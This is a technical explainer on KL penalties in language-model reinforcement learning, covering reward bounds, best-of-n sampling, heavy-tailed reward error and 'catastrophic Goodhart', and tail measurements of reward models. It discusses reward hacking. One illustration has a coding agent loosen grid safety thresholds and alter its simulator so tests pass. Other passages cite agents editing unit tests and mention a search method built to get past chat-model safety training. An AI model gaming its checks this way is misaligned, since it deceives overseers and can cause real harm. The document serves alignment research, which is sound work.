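The bound is exact when U is normally distributed under the reference. Tilting then raises the average of U by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The divergence is σ²/(2β²), and substituting it into the bound gives σ²/β, which matches the actual increase. Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence, so the average proxy reward rises by one standard deviation at half a nat, two at 2 nats, and four at 8 nats.

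Mroueh emphasises that the square-root bound comes from the tails of the reward under the reference policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. Gains can exceed it when the tails are heavier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that a KL limit can then permit unlimited gains in proxy reward, a failure the next section explains. A reward confined to a fixed range is always sub-Gaussian, but Mroueh says most reward models have no built-in range.

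The same bound applies to any other quantity that is light-tailed under the reference. If true utility G has parameter σ_G, a policy within K nats of the reference can't have an average true utility more than σ_G√(2K) above or below the reference's. This is the best general guarantee that a KL limit provides, since it assumes nothing about how the proxy is wrong, but it is weak at large budgets. At 8 nats, average true utility could still fall by 4σ_G.

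There is also an exact formula for what the best policy gains. The tilting formula gives U = β log(π*/π0) + β log Z. Averaging this under π*, then under π0, and subtracting yields

gain in U = β [ KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*) ].

In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, a 50/50 reference and β = 0.5, the two divergences are 0.328 and 0.434 nats. Half their sum is 0.381, which is the rise in expected reward from 0.5 to 0.881. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula and says that it disproves the square-root relationship reported in earlier experiments. That claim goes too far, because the two divergences are equal for a normally distributed reward, and the new formula then reduces to σ√(2 KL). For other sub-Gaussian rewards, the square root is an upper limit that the best policy may not reach.

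All of these limits assume that the reference stays fixed. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators and periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training, because a penalty toward an outdated reference slows learning. After each replacement, the penalty measures divergence from the new reference, so the policy can move further from the original. With a normally distributed reward, ten rounds of 1 nat each raise the average reward by 14.1 standard deviations. The same increase with a fixed reference would require a divergence of 100 nats.

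### Picking the best of n samples

A simpler way to optimise a proxy is to draw n outputs from the reference and keep the one with the highest score. This needs no training and no β, but it too departs from the reference by a limited amount:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

In best-of-n sampling, an output that scores higher than a share u of the reference's outputs is selected only if the other n − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n samples could be the one selected, so selection makes that output n·u^(n−1) times as likely as under the reference. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence from the reference, log n − (n − 1)/n.

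The figures below are for a proxy reward that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1:

| Samples drawn | KL divergence | Average gain from picking the best | Largest possible gain at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 3.24 | 3.44 |

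Picking the best of n samples, or best-of-n, gets more than 90 per cent of the possible gain in every row. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar result with real language models on two tasks, one about safe answers and the other about summaries. Best-of-n came close to the theoretical limit at each level of divergence. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, gained substantially less reward for the same divergence. So two models can be equally far from the reference but have optimised the proxy to different degrees. The drawback of best-of-n is that it needs about 60,000 samples for each answer to reach a divergence of 10 nats.

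Mroueh proves that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and each score identifies one output, and that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions. The bound can be far above the true divergence. If half of the reference's answers are correct and the score records only correctness, best-of-n can't diverge from the reference by more than log 2, or 0.69 nats, even with 1,000 samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives another case, in which the three best outputs have probabilities of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. As n grows, the divergence levels off whenever the samples are likely to include one of these outputs but not yet the next, while the formula's value keeps rising. Using the formula to report how far a model has moved may therefore overstate the distance.

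### When limited optimisation beats none

A KL limit is only worth having if an agent that stays near the reference can still improve on it. Suppose the reference gives an ordinary answer 90 per cent of the time, with proxy reward and true utility both 0. It gives a good answer 9.99 per cent of the time, with both equal to 1. One time in 10,000, it gives an answer that exploits a flaw in the proxy, with a proxy reward of 2 and a true utility of −10. As β falls, the best policy changes as follows:

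| β | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the reference | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 nats | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 nats | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1/3 | 1.04 nats | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 1.74 nats | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 2.48 nats | 1.07 | −0.40 |
| 0.1 | 8.73 nats | 1.96 | −9.52 |

The agent first shifts from ordinary answers to good ones, which are common enough under the reference policy to incur little KL penalty. By the time β reaches 0.25, it uses the exploit often enough to lower true utility, which is overoptimisation. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the fall in true utility.

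Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide a formula that describes the whole curve. Under the best policy for U, the change in any other quantity, such as G, is

change in G = Cov₀(G, exp(U/β)) / Z,

where Cov₀ is the covariance among the reference's own outputs. When β is large, this is close to Cov₀(G, U)/β. A slight push therefore helps if the proxy and true utility tend to rise together in what the reference already does. As β falls, the exponential gives more and more weight to the highest proxy scores, and the change depends increasingly on whether those particular outputs are any good.

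In principle, a designer could estimate this before training by sampling from the reference and having people judge the samples. But a batch of 1,000 samples would contain no instance of the exploit in this example about 90 per cent of the time. The estimate would then show true utility rising steadily toward 1 as β falls.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove results about both ends of such a curve. Their agent knows its environment and chooses a policy to maximise a proxy that depends only on outcomes. They compare this policy with the best one that could be chosen without knowing the environment or the true reward. Random motor commands are an example of a policy chosen without this knowledge, and a robot that runs on them falls over and does no great harm.

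They show that fully optimising the proxy leads to catastrophe, meaning a result below a safety threshold no higher than that baseline, unless the proxy contains a huge amount of information about the true reward. In one of their illustrations, a coding agent runs an electricity grid, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes, or of different clusters of similar outcomes, are independent of each other and of what the agent can achieve. Human preferences are more regular than that, so a proxy could probably avoid catastrophe with less information than the theorem requires.

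For the near end, they prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. It assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, a reference that chooses evenly among the policies that look best in advance, and some chance that these policies actually differ in how well they do. Under these assumptions, however little information about the true reward a designer can convey, there is a proxy within that limit and a KL penalty strength that together give a better expected result than the baseline.

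The proof constructs the proxy as U = ηG + noise, where G is the true utility, η is a small positive number, and the noise is normally distributed and independent of G. Making η smaller reduces the proxy's information about G as far as required. As the agent begins to optimise, its expected true utility rises at a rate equal to η times the expected variance of true utility among the reference's policies. This variance is positive because some policies are better than others, so a little optimisation must help.

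This supports KL limits in general more than any particular use of them. The theorem proves that a suitable proxy exists, and the one in the proof has errors unrelated to true utility. A real reward model might be most wrong about the worst outputs. The theorem also doesn't establish where the peak is or how high it is. For example, if two policies look equally good in advance, but one will actually earn 1 and the other −1, the expected gain with η = 0.1 and β = 10 is only about 0.01.

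The penalty in the theorem compares the probabilities of choosing whole policies, whereas the usual penalty in language-model training compares the probabilities of tokens. Limiting the divergence between distributions over policies also limits the total divergence in the agent's behaviour, but the converse doesn't hold. Marklund and colleagues still regard staying close to a pretrained model and stopping training early as practical ways to constrain an agent, though they add that both methods also limit how much good it can do.

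### Current use in language-model training

In research from 2025 and 2026, whether language-model training keeps the penalty depends largely on where the reward comes from. When the reward is a learned model of human preferences, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty as typical, because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Practice varies more when a program checks the answer, as in mathematics or coding. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty as common there too, and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) includes it in a theoretical analysis. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) keeps it while training a model to unlearn material, so that the model's other behaviour doesn't drift. But *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) removes the penalty by setting β to zero, following work from 2025. One likely reason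 is that reward errors seem less of a threat when a program checks the answer, since *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes such rewards as reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy. That is true only if the agent can't alter the checker, and Marklund and colleagues cite reports of agents that modified unit tests to improve their scores. The other reason is that the penalty can hold training back. He and colleagues argue that it slows learning and ties the model to a reference that is usually worse than the model could become. In their image generators, they found it enough to penalise the roughly 10 per cent of samples whose rewards looked least trustworthy.

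## Why can a KL penalty fail when reward error is heavy-tailed?

A KL penalty limits how far an agent can raise its proxy reward only if very high rewards are rare enough under the reference policy. Otherwise, the agent can copy the reference policy almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output with an enormous proxy reward. This can raise its average proxy reward without limit while keeping the KL penalty close to zero. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart if true utility ends up no higher than under the reference policy. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

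Whether high-scoring outputs are rare enough depends on the upper tail of the reward, which is the probability P(U > t) that an output from the reference scores above t. The tail is heavy if exp(at)·P(U > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive a. The tails t⁻³ and exp(−√t) are heavy. The tail exp(−t) is light, because with a = 1/2 the product is exp(−t/2), which shrinks. Normal distributions have even lighter tails.

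### A small probability of a huge reward

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M and any ε above zero, there is another distribution whose mean is above M and whose KL divergence from Q is below ε.

To prove it, shift the rewards so that their mean under the reference is zero. Pick a number c above M and a threshold t much larger than c. Multiply the probabilities of rewards above t by one constant so that they add up to c/t, and multiply the rest by another constant so that the total is still 1. The rewards above t now contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the mean. The contribution of the other rewards goes to zero as t grows, so for large enough t the new mean is above M.

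Write p for the reference's probability of exceeding t. The KL divergence is then

(c/t) log((c/t)/p) + (1 − c/t) log((1 − c/t)/(1 − p)),

the same expression that gave the cost of an event in the previous section. The second term goes to zero because c/t and p both do. The first is at most (c/t) log(1/p). Because the tail is heavy, p is eventually larger than exp(−at) for any positive a, so log(1/p) is less than at and the first term is less than ac. Since a can be as small as we like, this term goes to zero too.

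Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³ for t ≥ 1, so its mean reward is 1.5. Let the new policy exceed the threshold t with probability c/t, where c = 10. At t = 1,000, the new policy exceeds the threshold one time in 100, compared with one time in a billion for the reference. Outputs above the threshold have an average reward of 1,500, so they add 15 to the mean, which rises to about 16.5. The KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. At t = 100,000, the mean is still about 16.5, but the divergence is 0.0024 nats.

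The table gives the divergence for three different tails, each with c = 10:

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL with tail t⁻³ | KL with tail exp(−√t) | KL with tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 0.67 nats | 9.67 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 0.26 nats | 9.94 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 0.031 nats | 10.00 nats |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.00003 nats | 0.0031 nats | 10.00 nats |

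With the tail exp(−t), the construction raises the mean from 1 to 11, but its KL divergence from the reference is about 10 nats however large t is. No other policy could do much better, since the smallest divergence that gives a mean of 11 is 7.6 nats, achieved by exponentially tilting the reference. With the divergence limited to 0.15 nats, no policy could raise the mean above 1.65.

The tails differ because the reward at the threshold grows in proportion to t, while the penalty for reaching it grows with log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of exceeding t. With the tail exp(−t), log(1/p) equals t, so the penalty grows as fast as the reward. With the tail t⁻³, it is only 3 log t. For this second tail at t = 100,000, the new policy makes extreme outputs 100 billion times as likely as the reference does. The logarithm of that factor is only 25.3, and the KL divergence weights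 it by the new policy's probability of producing an extreme output, which is one in 10,000.

The target can be as high as we like. With c = 1,000 and a threshold of a billion, the mean rises to about 1,500 with a KL divergence of less than 0.00005 nats. Kwa and colleagues use the example of a Student t-distribution, whose tail also shrinks like t⁻³. They give the rewards above t a total probability of t^(−0.8), so as t increases, the mean grows without limit while the divergence goes to zero.

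Zhang and colleagues use a related construction based on the largest of n random values. Their selector picks the largest with a probability proportional to 1/log n and otherwise picks at random. A policy can do the same by using best-of-n a fraction 1/log n of the time and copying the reference otherwise. Its divergence is then always below 1 nat, because best-of-n itself diverges by less than log n. With the tail exp(−√t), the reference's mean is 2. A policy that chooses the best of a million samples one time in 14 has a mean of about 17, and one that chooses the best of a trillion one time in 28 has a mean of about 31.

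### Why there is no best policy

The first section showed that the best score under a KL penalty is β log Z, where Z is the average of exp(U/β) under the reference. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β, because

E₀[exp(U/β)] ≥ exp(t/β) P(U > t),

and the right side grows without limit as t increases.

So no policy is best, since for any policy with a finite score, another scores higher. The tilting formula doesn't define a policy either, because it divides by Z, which is infinite. Increasing β doesn't fix this. At β = 1,000,000, the policy above with a mean of about 1,500 still scores about 1,450, while the reference scores 1.5. With the tail exp(−t), by contrast, Z is infinite only when β ≤ 1, so a larger β restores a best policy.

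A real language model accepts only finitely many texts, so its rewards have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over the range it covers. Because the reward has a maximum, a best policy exists, but it can change abruptly with β. Suppose the reward has the tail t⁻³ but stops at 10,000, which the reference reaches once in a trillion outputs. The best policy reaches that level about twice in 100 million outputs at β = 1,000, about once in 2,000 at β = 500, and about 90 per cent of the time at β = 300. With a maximum of 100,000, the change happens at a β roughly eight times larger. A designer who doesn't know the highest possible reward therefore can't tell which values of β are safe.

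### From rewards to language models

Theorem 1 is about distributions of rewards, but a language model chooses tokens, so Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. This works because the model's choices fully determine the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The proof starts with complete texts. As before, we scale up the probability of every text whose reward is above t by one constant and scale down the rest by another. Because texts with the same reward get the same factor, the divergence between the original and rescaled distributions of texts equals the divergence between their distributions of rewards, which we can make as small as we like.

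It then constructs a policy that generates texts from this new distribution. After any partial text, the policy gives each possible next token the probability that it comes next under the new distribution. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the text's probability under that distribution. The total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, so the average per token is also below ε. At first, the policy only slightly favours tokens that could lead to an extreme text, but it favours them more strongly once such a text is well under way.

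When chance affects the outcome, this last step can fail. Suppose an agent buys lottery tickets and the prizes are heavy-tailed. No policy can make winning numbers come up more often, so the heavy tail doesn't help the agent raise its average. The step works only if the agent can cause the extreme rewards through its choices. A language model can't change the distribution of prompts either, so the argument applies separately to each prompt whose possible answers have heavy-tailed rewards.

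### What happens to true utility

The argument so far concerns only the proxy reward U. By Theorem 2, if true utility G is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits how high G's average can go, and any increase goes to zero as the divergence does. This follows from the inequality in the previous section, gain ≤ β KL + β log E₀[exp((G − μ)/β)], where μ is now the reference's average true utility. Because G is light-tailed, the right side is finite for large enough β. As the divergence goes to zero, we can let β grow without bound, but slowly enough that both terms go to zero.

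Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3. If true utility is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose average proxy reward is as high as we like but whose average true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. In the t⁻³ example, if true utility G is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the policy that gains 15 units of proxy reward at a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats gains at most 0.07 units of true utility.

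True utility can also fall, which is consistent with "no higher". The definition of a heavy tail used here covers only high values, so G can be light-tailed by that definition and still have a heavy tail of very low values. Suppose every output with a proxy reward above the threshold does as much harm as it appears to do good, so that its true utility is −U. The policy at t = 100,000 then lowers average true utility by about 15, again with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats.

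If the extreme rewards are instead accurate, G is heavy-tailed too, and the same small change in behaviour produces a huge real benefit. Corollary 1 excludes this case by assuming that G is light-tailed. A KL limit hardly restricts the average of any heavy-tailed quantity, so whether true utility rises or falls depends on what the extreme outputs are like.

Some readers thought "catastrophic" was too strong a word for a result that leaves true utility where it started. In the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (2023), a blog post they later developed into the paper, Thomas and Kwa explained that they meant an analogy with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill entirely while learning another. They also argued that the starting point may itself be bad. A company that trains a base model to be helpful and harmless has failed if the resulting model is no better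 aligned than the base model.

### When the error is light-tailed

By Theorem 4, a KL penalty works well if G and X are both light-tailed, G has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution. True utility under the best policy then grows without limit as β goes to zero.

The theorem needs the error to be independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues mention this assumption elsewhere in the paper but omit it from the formal statement, which is false without it. For example, let true utility G be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the error X be −2G. Both are light-tailed and G has no upper limit, but the proxy reward U is −G, so raising it lowers true utility. The best policy's average true utility is −1/β, which goes to minus infinity as β goes to zero.

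The best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(U/β), which equals exp(G/β) × exp(X/β). If X is independent of G, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of G, so true utility is the same as if the agent had optimised G directly with the same β, and it rises as β falls.

The error still wastes much of the divergence. Suppose G and X are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. At β = 1, the proxy reward rises by 10, but only 1 unit of that is true utility. The policy diverges from the reference by 5 nats, whereas half a nat would have produced the same gain in true utility if the proxy had no error.

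Theorem 4 also requires tails lighter than every exponential. The definition of light-tailed allows a tail of exp(−t), but with that tail no best policy exists when β is 1 or less, so the theorem's limit as β goes to zero would be undefined.

Independence is sufficient but not always necessary. When G and X are jointly normal, the best policy changes average true utility by (Var(G) + Cov(G, X))/β, which is positive whenever Cov(G, X) > −Var(G). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove a similar result for an agent that accepts only outputs with high proxy rewards. If G has a larger variance than X, true utility grows with the threshold whatever their covariance. The example with X = −2G doesn't meet this condition, because the error's standard deviation is twice that of true utility.

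### Accepting only high scores

Kwa and colleagues also study an agent without a KL penalty, which picks at random from the outputs with a proxy reward of at least t. It could do this by sampling from the reference policy until an output's proxy reward reaches t.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It assumes that X and G are independent, that G has a finite mean, and that X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. A variable is subexponential if the sum of two independent copies is about twice as likely as a single copy to exceed a very high threshold, because usually only one of the copies is extreme. The upper tail of G must also be lighter than that of X by more than a factor of t. Then, as t increases and the agent becomes more selective, the average of G among accepted outputs approaches its average under the reference, so the gain in G from selection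 approaches zero.

This happens because a good output is hardly more likely than an ordinary one to pass a high threshold. If the probability of an error of at least t falls as t⁻³ and the threshold is 1,000, an output with G = 3 needs an error of at least 997, which is only 0.9 per cent likelier than an error of at least 1,000. The proof shows that this holds for nearly all typical values of G. The remaining cases are too rare to matter, because G and X are unlikely to both be moderately large and G is much less likely than X to be extreme.

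If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold is 10, an output with G = 3 passes about 168 billion times as often as one with G = 0. Theorem 6 assumes that G is independent of X and has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. As the threshold rises, outputs with G above g + 1 then become overwhelmingly more likely to pass than outputs with G below g, for any level g, so true utility grows without limit.

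The exponential tail exp(−t) meets neither theorem's conditions, because the ratio in Theorem 6 is always 1/e, about 0.37. If G is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of G among accepted outputs approaches 1 as the agent becomes more selective, so the gain in true utility levels off.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also concludes that the result of optimising a flawed measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

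If the error is independent of true utility G, accepting only outputs that score at least some threshold t can't make average utility worse than the reference's. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the appendix to the blog post, proves this. For any fixed error x, an output is accepted when G is at least t − x. Keeping only the outputs with higher G can't lower the average of G, and since this is true for every x, it is true overall.

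### Errors that depend on true utility

Readers of the original blog post doubted that real errors are independent of true utility. One pointed out that smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with many more artificial faces than people. An agent that seeks out smiles will tend to create situations in which smiles don't indicate happiness.

Kwa and colleagues would like to replace independence with a weaker assumption, but they show in a footnote that one natural candidate fails. This candidate assumes that the proxy's error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true utility, G. In their counterexample, G is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 4 when G is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. They state that the average of G among outputs with a proxy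 reward of at least t goes to 0 as t increases.

As the threshold t increases, the average G of accepted outputs approaches 1. An output can reach a high threshold in two ways: G can be at least t with no error, or G can be between −1 and 1 with a large positive error. These probabilities shrink roughly like exp(−t²/2) and exp(−t²/8), so at high thresholds nearly all accepted outputs have G between −1 and 1. Within that range, an output with a higher G needs a smaller error, which multiplies its chance of passing by roughly exp(tG/4). Accepted outputs therefore concentrate near G = 1, the top of the range, and their average G is about 0.77 at t = 20 and 0.96 at t = 100.

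The correction doesn't affect the point of the example, because true utility stays bounded either way. If the error had the same variance at every level of G, Theorem 6 would apply and true utility would grow without limit. Removing the error for the best outputs makes the result much worse, because they no longer benefit from lucky overestimates while mediocre outputs still do. With a KL penalty, the best policy's average true utility in this example also approaches 1 as β goes to zero.

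Optimising an unbiased proxy can even be worse than not optimising at all. For example, suppose G is again normally distributed and the error is zero when G is positive. When G is negative, the error is exp(|G|) or −exp(|G|) with equal probability. An output whose proxy reward reaches a threshold of 1,000 is far more likely to have a G of about −7 and a large positive error than a G of 1,000. As the threshold rises, the selected outputs get worse, and their average G goes to minus infinity.

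Majka and El-Mhamdi examine a case in which true utility, G, is never negative and a large error is likely only when G is close to zero. G has the tail exp(−t) and a mean of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed. As the acceptance threshold rises, the average G among accepted outputs falls toward zero. If the error had the same distribution but were independent of G, the average would return to 1. The fall is faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 100, the average is about 0.0001 with an error tail of t⁻² and about 0.000001 with t⁻³. This is because an error of a given size requires a smaller G in their construction when the tail is lighter, so the result doesn't mean that lighter tails are generally more dangerous.

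### Would training lead to these policies?

Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training with a heavy-tailed reward always ends in catastrophic Goodhart. The policies they construct are one family among many with high scores. Since no policy is best, the result depends on how training proceeds. They think training is more likely to increase both proxy reward and KL divergence than to drive the divergence to zero. If both increase, true utility might rise too.

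The policies that diverge least from the reference are also the hardest to find. Language models are usually trained on their own outputs, and at a threshold of 100,000, the reference produces an output with a high enough reward only once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so training would probably never sample one by chance. Training could still reach such outputs gradually if outputs with fairly high rewards lead to outputs with higher ones. Someone watching the rewards would probably notice, since a reward of 100,000 stands out when the average is 1.5. The problem is harder to notice after training, because the final policy at that threshold behaves like the reference 9,999 times in 10,000.

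Another way to avoid the problem is to use a reward with a maximum and a minimum, because the square-root bound from the previous section then applies. The gain in proxy reward is at most the width of the reward's range times √(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats, that is 0.035 for rewards between 0 and 1, but about 35,000 for rewards between 0 and a million, so the range must be narrow to give real protection. Clipping the reward can also create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers clipped its reward, it would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. In other cases clipping can be harmless, as in Atari games, where designers commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

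A KL penalty can still fail if the designer limits only the value of a high average reward, because individual rewards can still be enormous. Suppose the objective is σ(E[U]) − β KL, where σ levels off at 1, as the logistic function does. With β = 1 in the t⁻³ example, the reference scores 0.82, and the policy with a mean of 16.5 at 0.0024 nats scores 0.998. Any policy that scores above 0.99 must have a divergence below 0.01 nats, so a normally distributed true utility with a standard deviation of 1 can't have risen by more than 0.14. As scores approach 1, the divergence must approach zero, and Kwa and colleagues conclude from Theorem 2 that every near-optimal policy for this objective has almost no more true utility than the reference. If the designer applied σ to each output's reward before averaging, the rewards would be bounded and this argument would fail.

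Kwa and colleagues also think catastrophic Goodhart is likely when the designer caps the divergence, or keeps adjusting β to hold it near a target, as some language-model training does. They imagine an agent that can change the quality of its ordinary outputs, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme its exploits are. Making the exploits more extreme adds a lot of proxy reward but little divergence, so the agent does best by using the allowed divergence for extreme exploits instead of for improving quality.

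This trade-off can be lopsided. Suppose the KL budget is 1 nat, and quality is normally distributed under the reference with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent used the whole budget to raise quality, it would gain 1.41. Suppose there is also an exploit worth 1,500 that the reference produces once in a billion outputs. To maximise the proxy reward, the agent uses the exploit about 5.9 per cent of the time and raises quality by only 0.012. If the exploit is worth 150,000 and the reference produces it once in 10¹⁵ outputs, the agent uses it 3.3 per cent of the time and raises quality by 0.0002. The rewards here have a maximum, so a bound alone doesn't prevent the problem. But the calculation assumes that training has found the exploit and that the agent can change quality and its use of the exploit separately.

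## Are real reward errors heavy-tailed, and do failures require it?

The reward models that researchers have tested look light-tailed, at least as far into the tails as sampling can reach. But optimising a proxy can lower true utility even when every tail is light, and even when the reward is always 0 or 1.

### How to test a tail

Nobody can measure the error X directly, because that would require knowing each output's true utility. Researchers instead score a large sample of outputs with the reward model and look at the highest scores. Kwa and colleagues did this with probability plots and the Hill estimator.

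A probability plot shows each score against the value expected at its rank in a sample from a known distribution, such as the normal or the exponential. If the points form a straight line, the distribution fits. On an exponential plot, a heavy tail curves upwards ever more steeply, while a tail lighter than exponential bends downwards.

The Hill estimator measures how quickly the highest scores thin out. Take the k highest scores, x₁ to x_k, and the next one down, x_(k+1), and compute

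(1/k) Σ log(x_i / x_(k+1)).

For a tail of t⁻³ this averages 1/3 whatever k is, because a score that exceeds a threshold has a 1/8 chance of exceeding twice that threshold, however high the threshold is. For lighter tails the estimate keeps falling as k shrinks. In a sample of 30,000 scores, the average values are roughly:

| Highest scores used (k) | Tail t⁻³ | Tail exp(−√t) | Tail exp(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
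| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The tail exp(−√t) is heavy, so a KL penalty fails against it, but its Hill estimate falls towards zero just as the exponential's does. A falling Hill estimate is therefore evidence against tails like t⁻³ but not against every heavy tail, and the exponential plot is needed to check for the others. The estimate also depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary for a reward model trained on comparisons. Adding 5 to every exponential score lowers the estimate at k = 100 from 0.15 to 0.09.

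### Two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 7B-chat.

Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text were both close to normal. For the Llama text, the Hill estimate never settled and the exponential plot bent downwards. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, with an outlier on the exponential plot and a Hill estimate of about 0.20 at the high end. A steady 0.20 would indicate a tail of t⁻⁵, but an exponential sample of the same size gives a similar value when k is a few hundred. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the result on Llama's text,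 because no one would use a random-token generator as a reference policy.

They also searched for sequences that score highly on Starling, with a method originally developed to find text that gets past a chat model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. Llama gives this sequence a log-probability of about −1,340, or roughly one chance in 24,000 per token. A policy that copied Llama 99 per cent of the time and produced this sequence the other 1 per cent would have a KL divergence of

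0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 nats,

and would gain 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.02 units of reward. (The paper prints 0.026, which doesn't match its own subtraction.) With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could always answer from the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's outputs. If the scores are normal, the best use of that budget raises the average by about five standard deviations.

In the heavy-tailed examples of the previous section, reward grew much faster than the logarithm of its rarity. Here, 1.9 units of extra reward come with 1,340 nats of rarity. For any β above 0.0015, the best policy would almost never produce this sequence.

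### What a sample can miss

We can learn little from a sample of 30,000 about outputs that the reference produces once in a million attempts. Suppose the scores are normal, except that one output in a million is scored from the t⁻³ tail. The sample would contain no such output 97 per cent of the time, and every test above would then give a light-tailed result. The distribution would still be heavy-tailed, and the tail's rarity barely makes it harder to exploit. Raising the average score by 15 with a threshold of 100,000 takes 0.0038 nats, compared with 0.0024 when every output came from that tail.

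The search was meant to cover this gap, but Kwa and colleagues say it explored only a small part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. It also optimised reward alone. The dangerous outputs are those whose reward is high relative to how rare they are, so a search that rewarded high scores and penalised rarity would be a better test.

A reward model that accepts finitely many texts can only be effectively heavy-tailed, and this requires its rewards to reach large values. The search of Starling found no such values, which supports but does not prove the conclusion that Starling was safe from catastrophic Goodhart with Llama as the reference. The evidence on the Pythia model is weaker because Kwa and colleagues tested it only on random tokens.

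### Measurements since 2024

Later work mostly agrees. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores that a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave to a small Llama model's attempts at competition mathematics. In nine examples beyond its first two, the top 20 per cent of scores fit the tail of a normal distribution, although the rest were skewed or had several peaks. But in a normal distribution the top 20 per cent starts less than one standard deviation above the mean, so this is weak evidence about one-in-a-million outputs. Zhang and colleagues also write that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to build them into the training signal.

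*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a test can easily indicate a heavy tail that isn't there. Zhou measured the toxicity of text from four language models with a classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1. The tail index, which the Hill estimator also estimates, was between 0.9 and 1.2 for the top 5 per cent of scores. That would mean the probability of a score above t falls roughly as 1/t, which is impossible for a score capped at 1. For one model, the index was 1.21 in the top 5 per cent and −1.01 in the top 1 per cent. After Zhou converted each probability s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), the four indices for the top 1 per cent were between −0.18 and 0.

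Small samples also produced false results. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that distinguishing two indices that differ by 0.1 requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold per model, or about 31,000 prompts if the threshold marks off the top 5 per cent.

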